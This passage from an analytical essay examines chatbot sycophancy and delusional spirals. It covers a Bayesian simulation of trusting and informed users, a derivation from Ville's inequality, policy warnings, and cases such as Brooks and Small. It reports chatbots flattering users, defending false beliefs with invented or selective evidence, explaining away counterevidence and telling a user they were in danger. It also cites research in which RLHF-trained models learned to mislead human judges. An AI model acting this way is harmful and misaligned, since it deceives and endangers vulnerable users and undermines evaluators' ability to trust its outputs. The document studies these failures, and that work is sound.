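The most substantial evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which cites both February papers among the reasons for concern. The researchers gave each of 1,500 participants ten tasks from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

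The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and its tone was flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the gap would grow. The more sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect, so sycophancy did work in the expected direction, but even this version did not drive people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

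A likely explanation is that the replies included opposing arguments as well as flattery. They gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but more than a third of the combined total were still against it, and some of these would have been new to the participant. The chatbot in the 2-4-6 experiment offered only one sequence per round, and a sequence that fitted the guess gave the person no reason to reconsider. The simulated chatbots likewise report one fact at a time. Those designs isolate the effect of selection, but they leave out the opposing arguments that a longer answer may include even when its tone is agreeable.

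Confidence rose in this experiment too, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, but accuracy in those tasks also improved, by 0.12. So a user who is more confident after talking to a chatbot has not necessarily been misled. A rise in confidence is a warning sign only if the user's knowledge has not also increased.

The findings don't rule out spirals. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the average effect of short conversations about ordinary decisions, and a harm that affects one user in a thousand would barely change that average. Their participants also had no theory of their own to defend. By the time Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy, he had spent days building chronoarithmics with it, and the arguments he got back were overwhelmingly on one side.

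## The view that doubt protects: an agreeable chatbot agrees with doubters too

Many proposals for preventing spirals assume that people who know about sycophancy will discount what a chatbot tells them and so stay safe. Two good arguments support this assumption. A chatbot that agrees with everything should also agree with doubts, and a person who understands how a source behaves should seldom be badly misled by it. Chandra and colleagues' simulation lets us quantify both.

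### Warnings and literacy messages

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general in the United States wrote to thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The Attorneys General (2025) asked for sixteen changes, including a warning about harmful outputs that stays visible on the screen where the user types, and prompt notice to anyone who may have received sycophantic or delusional outputs. Most of their other demands concerned the companies' conduct, such as safety tests, recalls and outside audits, so they were not relying on users' vigilance alone.

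New York's legislature passed a bill in March 2026 that would require a conspicuous notice that an AI system's outputs may be inaccurate. The bill is only 30 lines long (Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, 2026), and the governor had not acted on it by July 31 (EP, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Transparency Bill*, 2026). The European Union has required chatbots since August 2026 to disclose that they are artificial, but the rule does not address how a chatbot selects its replies (PPC Land).

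Psychologists have made similar proposals. According to The Learning Scientists' *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, the American Psychological Association wants parents and teachers to explain to adolescents that AI content can be wrong, what some bots are for and how to recognise misinformation. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through spirals, and suggested measures "as universal and as simple as an AI literacy message." The interviews can't show whether such a message would work, but they suggest why advice to stay away from chatbots might not. One interviewee refused to give them up because "I'm too productive with them."

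The information in a warning about a chatbot matters. In the simulation, if half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, a reply that agrees with the user should multiply the odds that her opinion is true by 1.14, while a reply that contradicts her should divide them by the full 1.5. If she knew only that half the replies were unreliable and assumed the errors were random, she would multiply or divide by 1.22 each time, trusting agreement too much and contradiction too little. A notice that outputs may be inaccurate could encourage that mistake, whereas a notice that the chatbot tends to take the user's side would not.

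### When the chatbot agrees with a doubt

If a chatbot validates whatever the user last said, a user who voices doubt about a claim should hear reasons to doubt it. For example, a trusting user might be 90 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. She says they might be safe after all, and the chatbot gives her a headline that supports this. She divides her odds by 1.5, which leaves 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. A second doubt brings her to 80 percent and a sixth to about 44 percent, even if every reply is flattery.

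There is some evidence that real chatbots do this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "validating doubts" among the ways the April 2025 update was sycophantic. OpenAI does not say which doubts it means. The same list includes fueling anger and reinforcing negative emotions, so the phrase may refer mainly to people's doubts about themselves or others rather than about a grand theory.

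The simulated user rarely takes advantage of this, because she voices each opinion in proportion to her belief in it. At 90 percent confidence, she expresses doubt in one round out of ten. When she instead says that vaccines are dangerous, a chatbot that always flatters raises her confidence to about 93 percent. Averaged over both cases, one round raises it to 92.4 percent. She needs doubt most when she is most confident, but at 99 percent she would express it in only one round out of a hundred.

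This limit does not apply to a user who doubts on purpose. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide which opinion to voice. A sycophantic reply is then equally likely to support either side, which makes the chatbot statistically identical to the one in the simulations that invents facts at random. With a chatbot that always flatters, the coin toss would cut her risk of a spiral within 100 rounds from 50 percent to about 23 percent. If she began undecided and alternated between the two opinions, each reply would cancel the one before, and her confidence in the falsehood would never exceed 60 percent.

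Arguing both sides is a slow way for a user to correct a false belief she is already convinced of. If the chatbot flatters her half the time, 55 percent of its replies will favor the truth, and she will need about 54 rounds on average to go from 90 percent confidence in the falsehood to even odds. She would need only about nine if she voiced nothing but doubts. But she would also abandon a true belief in about fourteen rounds by doing this, so one-sided doubt is not a reliable way to find out what is true.

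Someone in the middle of a spiral is unlikely to start doubting when it would help, so the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues have proposed planning for this in advance. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes their "digital safety plan" for people who have had psychotic episodes. With a clinician's help, the patient lists the themes of earlier delusions and the early signs of a relapse, and gives the chatbot permission to intervene if they return. The patient can also write a message to their future self for the chatbot to show when they are uncertain. Morrin and colleagues also want clinicians to learn how chatbots work, and mental health services to produce educational material for patients and families. They drew on 17 cases from news articles, which are enough to justify a trial of the plan but don't show that it works.

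The simulated doubt is also a plain statement of the opposite opinion. The argument therefore doesn't extend to requests for reassurance such as "Do I sound crazy?", because an agreeable chatbot would answer no.

Chat logs suggest that real chatbots don't just echo the user's last message either. A chatbot that did would endorse delusions about as often as the user does, but in the logs behind *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the share of messages endorsing delusions was nearly twice as high for chatbots as for users. Part of that gap may arise because chatbots' messages are longer and have more room for an endorsement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence that users presented, but gives no figure for how often.

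In the same work, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages. In one example, a user mentioned that an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience. The chatbot welcomed this doubt and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy." A reply like that could weaken the user's belief that the chatbot is sentient and still leave them with a higher opinion of their own importance.

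### A limit on how often an informed user can go wrong

A user who understands how the chatbot chooses its replies can still, through bad luck, become nearly certain of a falsehood. A theorem that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 sets a strict limit on how often this can happen.

A gambler sits down at a fair game with $1, can't bet more than he has, and will stop if he reaches $99. Because the game is fair, he leaves with $1 on average, however he varies his bets. If his chance of reaching $99 were more than 1 in 99, those wins alone would push the average above $1, and he can't go into debt to bring it back down. His chance of reaching $99 is therefore at most 1 in 99. Ville's inequality extends this bound to any quantity that can't fall below zero and whose expected next value is always its present value.

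Chandra and colleagues do not use the theorem, and its application to their model here is an original derivation, not a published result. Suppose that vaccines are safe. If the user has a correct picture of the chatbot, the odds she gives to their being dangerous behave like the gambler's money. They start at 1 to 1, and each reply multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. With an honest chatbot, six replies in ten support safety and multiply the odds by 2/3, and the other four multiply them by 1.5. The average multiplier is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1.5, which is exactly 1. For any chatbot, writing r for a reply, the average multiplier is

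sum over r of P(r | safe) × [P(r | dangerous) / P(r | safe)] = sum over r of P(r | dangerous) = 1

The first factor is how often each reply occurs when vaccines are safe, and the fraction in brackets is its likelihood ratio. P(r | safe) cancels, and the probabilities of all the possible replies add up to 1. Flattery changes the individual probabilities but not their sum. Since 99 percent confidence means odds of 99 to 1, Ville's inequality gives

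chance of ever reaching 99 percent confidence in the falsehood ≤ 1/99, or about 1 percent

This holds for conversations of any length, any number of headlines, and flatterers that lie as well as those that only select facts. It therefore doesn't depend on the settings Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

A trusting user with an honest chatbot has a correct picture of it, and her simulated rate is about 0.8 percent, just under the limit. If the chatbot always flatters, her picture is wrong, so the game is no longer fair and the limit doesn't apply to her.

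The informed user doesn't know the sycophancy rate, so she averages over every rate she thinks possible, and the limit of 1 in 99 applies only to the average risk over those rates. The risk at a single rate can exceed the limit, which is consistent with the published curves for informed users, which reach at most about 1.5 percent. With invented facts, spirals are less common under heavy flattery, which offsets the higher risk under moderate flattery. With truthful flattery, the risk is low when the chatbot seldom flatters. If the user knew that the true sycophancy rate was 0.3, the limit would apply at 0.3 too, so any excess arises because she doesn't know how much the chatbot flatters. In principle the excess could be larger. If she considered eleven rates equally likely, the risk at one of them could be as high as 11 in 99, provided that it was zero at the other ten.

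Agreement alone can't convince a user who knows that the chatbot may invent facts. Six confirmations in a row raise a trusting user's confidence from 50 percent to 92 percent, but they raise an informed user's only to 59 percent. However long the agreement continues, she never passes 60 percent, because unbroken agreement is itself a sign of constant flattery. Under the simulation's settings, her confidence in the falsehood can pass 60 percent only if the chatbot has contradicted her at least once when she voiced the truth.

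Some real users draw a similar conclusion. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts, describes people who noticed that ChatGPT validated any position and decided its feedback was meaningless. But only about 1.3 percent of the discussions reported such a loss of trust, while about 10 percent expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior.

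The starting odds also matter. The chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of a falsehood is at most its starting odds divided by 99. Someone who gives an outlandish theory odds of 1 to 1,000 has at most a 1 in 99,000 chance of becoming that sure of it. Someone who is already 90 percent sure when she becomes suspicious starts at odds of 9 to 1, so her limit is 1 in 11 unless she can also discount the earlier replies. A warning therefore helps much more if it comes before a spiral starts.

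### Small risks and a billion users

Chandra and colleagues say that informing users is valuable, but warn that even small risks matter at scale. They are right about the arithmetic. If a billion informed users each had a long conversation about a claim they were undecided on, a limit of 1 in 99 would still allow about ten million of them to become nearly certain of a falsehood.

But trusting users of a completely honest chatbot would produce about 7.7 million such cases under the same conditions, so most of the ten million can't be attributed to flattery. The benefit of being informed also grows with scale. If a billion trusting users talked to a chatbot that always flatters, about 500 million would spiral. For outlandish claims the totals are much smaller. At starting odds of 1 to 1,000, at most about 10,000 informed users in a billion would become nearly certain, and at odds of one to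 a million, about ten. These figures aren't forecasts, since real people don't reason like the simulated ones. The argument from scale is a good reason not to rely on warnings alone, but also a reason to issue them.

Commentary on the simulation has often blurred the difference between trusting and informed users. Both are ideal Bayesians, but the rate of one in two applies only to trusting users, who reason perfectly from a false assumption about their source. The Decoder's subheading "Even ideal model users fall for constant flattery" is wrong for informed users, who learn to ignore a constant flatterer. PPC Land's "Informing users helps, then stops helping" is also wrong, because informed users spiralled much less often than trusting users at every sycophancy rate. The United Nations University writes, "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion." That is accurate, but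 it would also be true of someone who had a run of bad luck with an honest source.

Chandra and colleagues also go further than their results when they advise against attributing spirals to "insufficient epistemic vigilance". They show that a user can spiral without being lazy or illogical. But their two kinds of user differ only in vigilance about the source, and that vigilance removes nearly all of the risk that flattery creates. A fairer conclusion is that someone can lack vigilance through no fault of her own, because nobody has told her how chatbots behave.

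Published criticism has mostly concerned what the simulation leaves out. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) objects that in existing models of spirals the chatbot is the only influence on the user, although beliefs also form in a society. Ghosh and colleagues criticize earlier work, including the simulation, for using heuristic arguments and case studies to explain how users fall into a spiral. Neither criticism gives a reason to think informed users are at greater risk than the simulation suggests.

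### Why a correct picture of the chatbot is hard to have

The case for doubt is weakest where it assumes that the user understands the chatbot correctly. Even a user who knows about sycophancy may misjudge how much of it to expect, because it varies by topic. Anthropic measured this in conversations where people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted the results on his blog in May 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Romantic attachments and spiritual revelations are common themes of spirals, so a user who had formed her impression of the chatbot on other topics would trust it too much on these.

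Anthropic's percentages count conversations, not replies, but using them as sycophancy rates in the simulation gives an idea of how much underestimating the rate can mislead a user. If the true rate is 38 percent, a user should multiply her odds by 1.20 for each agreeing reply, but if she assumes 9 percent, she will multiply them by 1.40. After ten agreeing replies, a user who started undecided would put the odds that her opinion is true at about 29 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

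A chatbot can also flatter users by disagreeing with them. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT told him he didn't, which was the flattering answer. Someone who had been warned that chatbots agree with their users could easily have mistaken that reply for an honest one. By the simulation's arithmetic, which gives contradictions their full weight, the reply would then have raised that person's confidence in the false belief more than simple agreement would have.

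## The view that doubt makes matters worse: a test the chatbot always passes

When a user mistakes a chatbot's reassurance for an honest answer, it can mislead her more than ordinary praise, because she thinks she has checked. This is the basis for the strong claim that someone who doubts a chatbot can end up worse off than someone who never questions it. Fewer people hold that view than the coverage of spirals suggests, and most who seem to hold it are describing how a chatbot behaved, not what its user came to believe.

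### Who says that doubt fails, and who says that it backfires

Chandra and colleagues say only that doubt fails to prevent spirals. Their informed users spiralled less often than trusting ones at every sycophancy rate, so doubt never backfires in the simulation. The Decoder describes the result the same way. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* goes too far in calling a spiral "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism," since only half of the trusting users spiralled even under constant flattery. Even if that claim were true, skepticism would be useless rather than harmful.

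Some forum writers take a similar position. On LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, one person in the thread *I can't tell if my ideas are good anymore because I talked* recommends instructing chatbots to be skeptical and critical. Another replies that this is the wrong next step for somebody who has already lost their bearings, and advises getting some distance from chatbots instead of adjusting them. The same commenter says the site's moderators hear from about 20 people a day who say they are working with AIs on important patterns, most of which make little sense.

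Researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick claim that doubting a chatbot makes matters worse. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes their study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 responded with more forceful arguments for it. Kate Kellogg of MIT concluded that checking, meant to solve the problem of unreliable answers, had caused another.

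The study probably involved 244 consultants, 72 of whom tried to validate GPT-4's answers. Walsh mentions only the 72, while Stackpole (2026) gives the total in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Downes, who comments on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend its choice.

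A bigger gap is that the published accounts include no measure of the consultants' confidence. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says the user is persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the answer. Someone who gives in from fatigue has not become more confident in it. The consultants were also questioning GPT-4's recommendation, whereas people in spirals often question a theory they helped build and want to be true.

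Journalists and lawyers have described spirals in similar terms. CBS News reports that when Micky Small asked whether her promised soulmate was real, "ChatGPT pushed back harder." Brooks's lawyers allege that it "doubled down on the manipulation" whenever he questioned it. Both statements describe the chatbot's replies, but Small came closer to describing an effect on her beliefs when she spoke to NPR. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT told her it had been with her through lifetimes, she first thought this was "absolutely insane." ChatGPT insisted, and the more it emphasized certain things, she said, "the more it felt like, well, maybe this could be true." She went from skeptical to convinced, but she attributes the change to ChatGPT's insistence, which might have worked just as well if she had never objected.

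### The argument in three premises

The strong claim rests on an argument with three premises:

1. When a user challenges a claim, the chatbot gives her a fuller defence of it than she had before.
2. She takes the defence as a test that the claim has passed.
3. People hold a belief that has passed a test more firmly than one they have never tested.

If all three premises are true, a user who doubts can end up more certain than if she hadn't asked. Researchers can check the first by challenging chatbots and the third by measuring people's certainty. The second depends on what the user thinks the chatbot would have told her if the claim were false.

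### The arithmetic of an uninformative test

As an illustration, suppose a user gives her theory a 10 percent chance of being true and asks the chatbot whether the theory is real. She thinks a candid chatbot would say "yes, it is real" 90 percent of the time if the theory were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. For her, a "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5. Her odds start at 1 to 9, and each "yes" multiplies them by 4.5. She gives the theory a 33 percent chance of being true after one "yes", 69 percent after two and 91 percent after three.

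In fact, this chatbot answers "yes" 95 percent of the time if a theory is true and 90 percent of the time if it is false. The correct ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so three such answers should raise her confidence from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. She would need more than 80 "yes" answers in a row to justify the confidence she reached after three.

She has reasoned correctly from a wrong estimate, as the trusting users in the simulation do, though she doesn't think of herself as trusting. She doubted the theory and asked about it three times, but she assumed the chatbot would have told her if it were false.

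This example doesn't yet establish the strong claim, because the chatbot would have flattered her anyway. If she had asked nothing, it might have given her theory three ordinary compliments. Suppose she multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each, because she knows that people often say nice things unprompted. She would then end up at 27 percent, compared with 91 percent if she asks, because she gives more weight to an answer she demanded than to unprompted praise. That is usually sensible with a friend or a doctor, since many people who would let a mistake pass in conversation will point it out when asked directly. But it is a mistake if the chatbot is no more candid when asked directly. A user who gave both kinds of reply the same weight would be no worse off for asking.

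There is some evidence that people overestimate how candid a chatbot is. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported two experiments with 1,604 participants in *Science* in March 2026. According to United Nations University, the participants rated a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one as equally objective. Mild criticism from the chatbot could make this mistake worse. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that a sycophantic chatbot may offer feedback that is interesting but doesn't threaten the user's idea. A user whose chatbot has criticized her notation may well assume it would also tell her if her theorem were false.

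Other users do not treat a chatbot's defence of its answer as a passed test. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user asked ChatGPT for sources on both sides of a contested topic, and it said that none existed for one side. When the user found many peer-reviewed papers for that side, ChatGPT dismissed them as outdated, although the papers it had recommended were older. The user concluded that ChatGPT was biased. Another called it "gaslighting" when ChatGPT kept rejecting their corrections.

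These users became less trusting after a challenge, which is the opposite of what the strong claim predicts. But they already had evidence from elsewhere, so they could tell the defence was bad. Brooks, by contrast, lacked the mathematical training to judge chronoarithmics. People who found such a defence convincing would also have had no reason to complain about it on Reddit, so the posts can't show how often the second premise fails.

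### Why repeated answers count as little more than one

The user in the example makes a second mistake by treating the three answers she received as independent evidence. She could multiply the three ratios if the answers came from three mathematicians who had never met. But if she asked one mathematician three times in an afternoon, the second and third answers would add little evidence, because someone who has just said "yes" will probably say it again.

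A chatbot's answers within a conversation are more like the single mathematician's. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text so far, and that text includes its own earlier replies. By the second time she asks, the conversation already contains a "yes" and perhaps several paragraphs in support of it. The correct calculation is

ratio for three answers = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first × ratio for the third, given the first two

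If the first "yes" makes further ones almost certain whether or not the theory is true, the second and third ratios are both close to 1, and only the first answer counts. The two mistakes have different effects on her confidence, starting from 10 percent:

| How she counts the answers | After one "yes" | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratio of 4.5, as separate evidence | 33 percent | 91 percent |
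| Her ratio of 4.5, later answers as repeats | 33 percent | 33 percent |
| The correct ratio of 1.06, as separate evidence | 10.5 percent | 12 percent |
| The correct ratio of 1.06, later answers as repeats | 10.5 percent | 10.5 percent |

Even if she were right about how candid the chatbot is, counting repeats as new evidence would wrongly raise her confidence from a reasonable 33 percent to 91 percent.

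*The Dynamics of Delusion* analyzed real chat logs and found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than either the user's influence on the chatbot or the chatbot's influence on the user. The study didn't single out replies to direct questions, but the chatbot is under the same influence when a user asks whether the theory is real.

Repetition can also be hard to notice. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants graded conversations in which ChatGPT responded to delusional users. GPT-5's "fancy language" at first made one of them think it was reinforcing a delusion. On a closer reading, the grader saw that the content was "the same thing over and over again." This is one remark about one conversation, but the grader was reading critically and had no stake in the answer. A user who hopes for a "yes" would more easily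 mistake new wording for a new reason.

A second chatbot's answer isn't independent if the user tells it the same story in the same hopeful tone. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks consulted Gemini twice. Gemini first told him that if chronoarithmics were viable, his mind would be "operating on a level almost unprecedented in human history." The answer was conditional, but ChatGPT agreed with it enthusiastically. About a week later, Brooks realized that he had been asking leading questions. He asked Gemini a neutral, hypothetical one in a new chat, and this time it put the chance at close to zero.

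A chatbot's answer depends on the conversation so far, but that doesn't always favor the delusion. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation, at three lengths, and had people rate their replies to worrying messages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the riskier models, and they tended to get worse as the history grew. The same material led Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant to give stronger safety responses. With those two models, a long delusional history would make a "no" more likely, and someone who kept asking would probably hear it more than once.

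### Why training on approval may reward a good defence

Raters who can't check an answer have to go by how convincing it seems. Preference tuning may therefore make a model more accurate, more persuasive or both. Where accuracy is hard to improve, persuasion may be the easier way to get higher ratings.

This could explain why the same training leads a chatbot both to agree with users and to defend claims they doubt. When a user objects to something the chatbot has said, it can satisfy her by giving way or by arguing well enough to remove her objection. If the claim is her own theory, a defence satisfies her both by answering her doubt and by telling her she was right. A concession would confirm her doubt but take away something she values.

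Older evidence on what raters reward fits this account. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In existing preference data, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models, the programs that developers train to predict such choices, sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Developers use preference models to supply the reward when training a chatbot, so these errors can carry over into the chatbot.

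Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer, and the answers came from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One task was to answer questions about long reading passages, and the other was to solve programming problems. After the training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs.

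On the reading questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments, which goes beyond simply being more agreeable. In the programming task, they wrote some faulty programs that still passed the judges' tests. The user in the example put the chance of a false positive, a "yes" to a false claim, at 20 percent when it was really 90. The study suggests that training on approval can raise the real chance without anyone intending it. However, the judges assessed single answers and did not argue with the model, so the study doesn't show what happens after a challenge.

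Work from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of the account. Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as higher in quality and more trustworthy, so people reward flattery. *The Polite Deception*, a blog post, cites a Princeton finding that preference training raised users' satisfaction by nearly 50 percent, while the models more often gave answers that conflicted with their internal confidence. In *The Age of AI Flattery*, David Rozado simulated users who pushed back and found that newer models tended to flatter them more than older ones. He suspects this is because developers rely on user feedback. However, a chatbot can flatter a user as easily when it concedes a point as when it defends one.

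Research on political persuasion suggests why a long defence might work. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. The most effective was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, which The Decoder reports made models 27 percent more convincing than a basic instruction did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the reward model in this research selected replies for persuasiveness, whereas ordinary preference tuning selects for approval. The experiments therefore show that developers can train a model to persuade, but not that they unintentionally do this when they train it to please users.

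The differences between the five models in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* also suggest that persuasive defence is not inevitable. Companies train all of their leading chatbots partly on people's preferences, yet two of the five became more careful as the delusional conversation went on. Other parts of training, such as deliberate work on safety, can evidently outweigh the tendency to seek approval.

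### How an objection tells the chatbot what to answer

A user who feels uneasy but doesn't say why gives the chatbot little to respond to. If she gives a reason, the chatbot can answer it without addressing the theory's other weaknesses. According to Milton, when Brooks pointed out that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

The reply answered Brooks's objection but gave no evidence for his theory. ChatGPT could have mentioned Leonardo to anyone without a diploma, whether their theory was brilliant or nonsense, so the example has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Brooks was implicitly asking how many people without mathematical training overturn number theory, and one famous painter doesn't change that number. Still, if the missing diploma was his main reason for doubt, he might have felt he had no reason left to doubt the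 theory.

Something similar happened to Small before her first meeting with the soulmate, who was supposed to be waiting on a bench above the sea. Bond reports that Small went to look at the place beforehand and couldn't find a bench. When she told ChatGPT, it said the location was slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile up the road. Small had tested the story away from the screen and found an error, but ChatGPT used what she told it to repair the story.

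*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* has a separate label for chatbot messages that explain away counterevidence with ad hoc excuses, selective evidence, "moving goalposts" or claims that nothing could disprove.

Stating an objection is reasonable in itself, since that is how people learn from teachers and reviewers, and a good answer to a precise objection is worth more than general encouragement. The user can judge the answer by asking whether the chatbot could have given it just as easily if she were wrong. It could easily have made the remark about Leonardo in that case, so the remark is not good evidence that she is right. A proof checked by an outside program would be good evidence, because the chatbot usually couldn't produce one as easily if she were wrong.

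### What a candid "no" would do

One objection to the strong claim is that a user who asks often enough should eventually hear the truth. If each check had an independent 20 percent chance of producing a candid "no", ten checks would produce at least one "no" about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). If a single "no" were enough to make her drop the theory, repeated doubt would protect her well.

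So the strong claim holds only if either the answers are correlated, which makes a "no" less likely in some conversations than ten separate chances would suggest, or the user doesn't let a "no" settle the matter. A user can keep believing after a "no" without being stubborn, even if she gives it full weight by her own estimates. In the example, she expects a "no" 10 percent of the time if her theory is true and 80 percent of the time if it is false, so a "no" divides her odds by 8. Two further "yes" answers multiply them by about 20, more than offsetting the "no". If she asks ten times and hears "no" twice, she will be more than 99 percent confident.

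If each check had a 20 percent chance of a "no", she would have about a 97 percent chance of being more confident after ten checks than when she began. Over many checks, her confidence tends to rise as long as the chatbot says "yes" more than about 58 percent of the time. The strong claim can therefore hold even if the chatbot sometimes says "no", provided the user treats the answers as votes, but it fails if she treats a "no" as a reason to stop and find out whether her belief is true.

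Brooks's record fits correlated answers better than independent ones. His lawyers say he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and it reassured him every time. If each check had an independent 20 percent chance of a "no", the probability of 50 reassurances in a row would be about 1 in 70,000. Either the chance of a "no" was much lower than 20 percent or the earlier answers influenced the later ones, and probably both are true.

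But the number of checks is also a problem for the strong claim. A user who multiplied her odds by 4.5 at every "yes" would be more than 99 percent sure after five and would have little reason to ask again. Brooks kept asking for three weeks. Perhaps each answer raised his confidence much less than in the example, or the reassurance wore off. He may also have been checking new claims as the story grew, which eventually included messages from aliens. The first two explanations would weaken the strong claim, because they imply that the passed tests had little lasting effect on his belief.

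Brooks did get one partial admission from ChatGPT. Milton reports that when Brooks asked whether it realized what a "hype man" it had become, it replied, "Guilty as charged, Captain." This candid answer should have made him discount its praise, but it briefly comforted him instead.

ChatGPT gave Small a plainer "no". After she had waited in vain on the beach, it dropped its persona and told her that if it had led her to expect something in real life, "that's actually not true." It soon returned to the persona, told her that the soulmate hadn't been ready and praised her courage in going. Over the following days it kept assuring her that the soulmate was on the way, and four weeks later she went to the bookstore.

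## Whether chatbots give way or defend the belief when challenged

The strong claim about doubt holds only if chatbots defend a belief when a user questions it, but they often give way. In tests with factual questions, chatbots easily give up their answers, even correct ones. Records of real spirals, however, contain elaborate defences of plainly false ideas. These findings are compatible because disputing a quiz answer and doubting a theory built with the chatbot are quite different requests.

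### Four replies to a doubt

A chatbot gives way when it drops whatever the user has questioned. When Torres questioned ChatGPT's honesty, it gave way, then drew him into a new belief. Some users stay attached even after they suspect a chatbot of lying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had come to harm. One of them told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied unknowingly, but that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight."

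A chatbot can also defend the belief with a new argument. In the same logs, one user's idea failed its first trial, which was supposed to produce a factor of a number. The chatbot replied that this didn't make the idea wrong, because it and the user were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification." The same reply could excuse any number of later failures. Another user brought the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress." We would expect published articles to deny a discovery that someone was suppressing, so no article could count against the belief any more.

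Sometimes the chatbot praises the user's doubt while still supporting the false belief. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models real conversations from people who had spiralled into false beliefs and recorded how the models replied. One user had noticed that a memory involving a car had never happened, and wondered whether something had implanted it as a vision. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered that the user had "caught it with perfect clarity" and that the memory was "a lovingly crafted energetic implant." Grok treated the user's discovery of the error as a sign of insight and confirmed the explanation the user had suggested.

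Praise of this sort isn't limited to delusional conversations, as Rozado's test of replies to pushback showed.

Finally, a chatbot can correct the belief and then go back to supporting it, as ChatGPT did with Micky Small after she had waited on the beach. A user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* complained that the chatbot sometimes claimed to have access to certain material and sometimes denied it. "I don't know what to believe with you anymore," the user wrote. Someone who gets both answers has probably heard the truth at least once, but can't tell which answer was true.

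### Why chatbots concede in a quiz

In a 2025 test called SycEval, Fanous and colleagues asked chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The chatbots changed their answers to suit the challenge in 58.2 percent of cases. They replaced a wrong answer with a correct one in 43.5 percent of cases and abandoned a correct answer in 14.7 percent. About three in four changes were therefore improvements, but users can't rely on a chatbot that gives way this readily to tell them which ones.

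A chatbot that gives way in a quiz may still not drop a false claim when someone in a spiral needs it to. In a quiz, the disputed answer is the chatbot's own, and the user has shown no attachment to it. The user's only stated opinion is that the answer is wrong, so the chatbot can win approval only by conceding.

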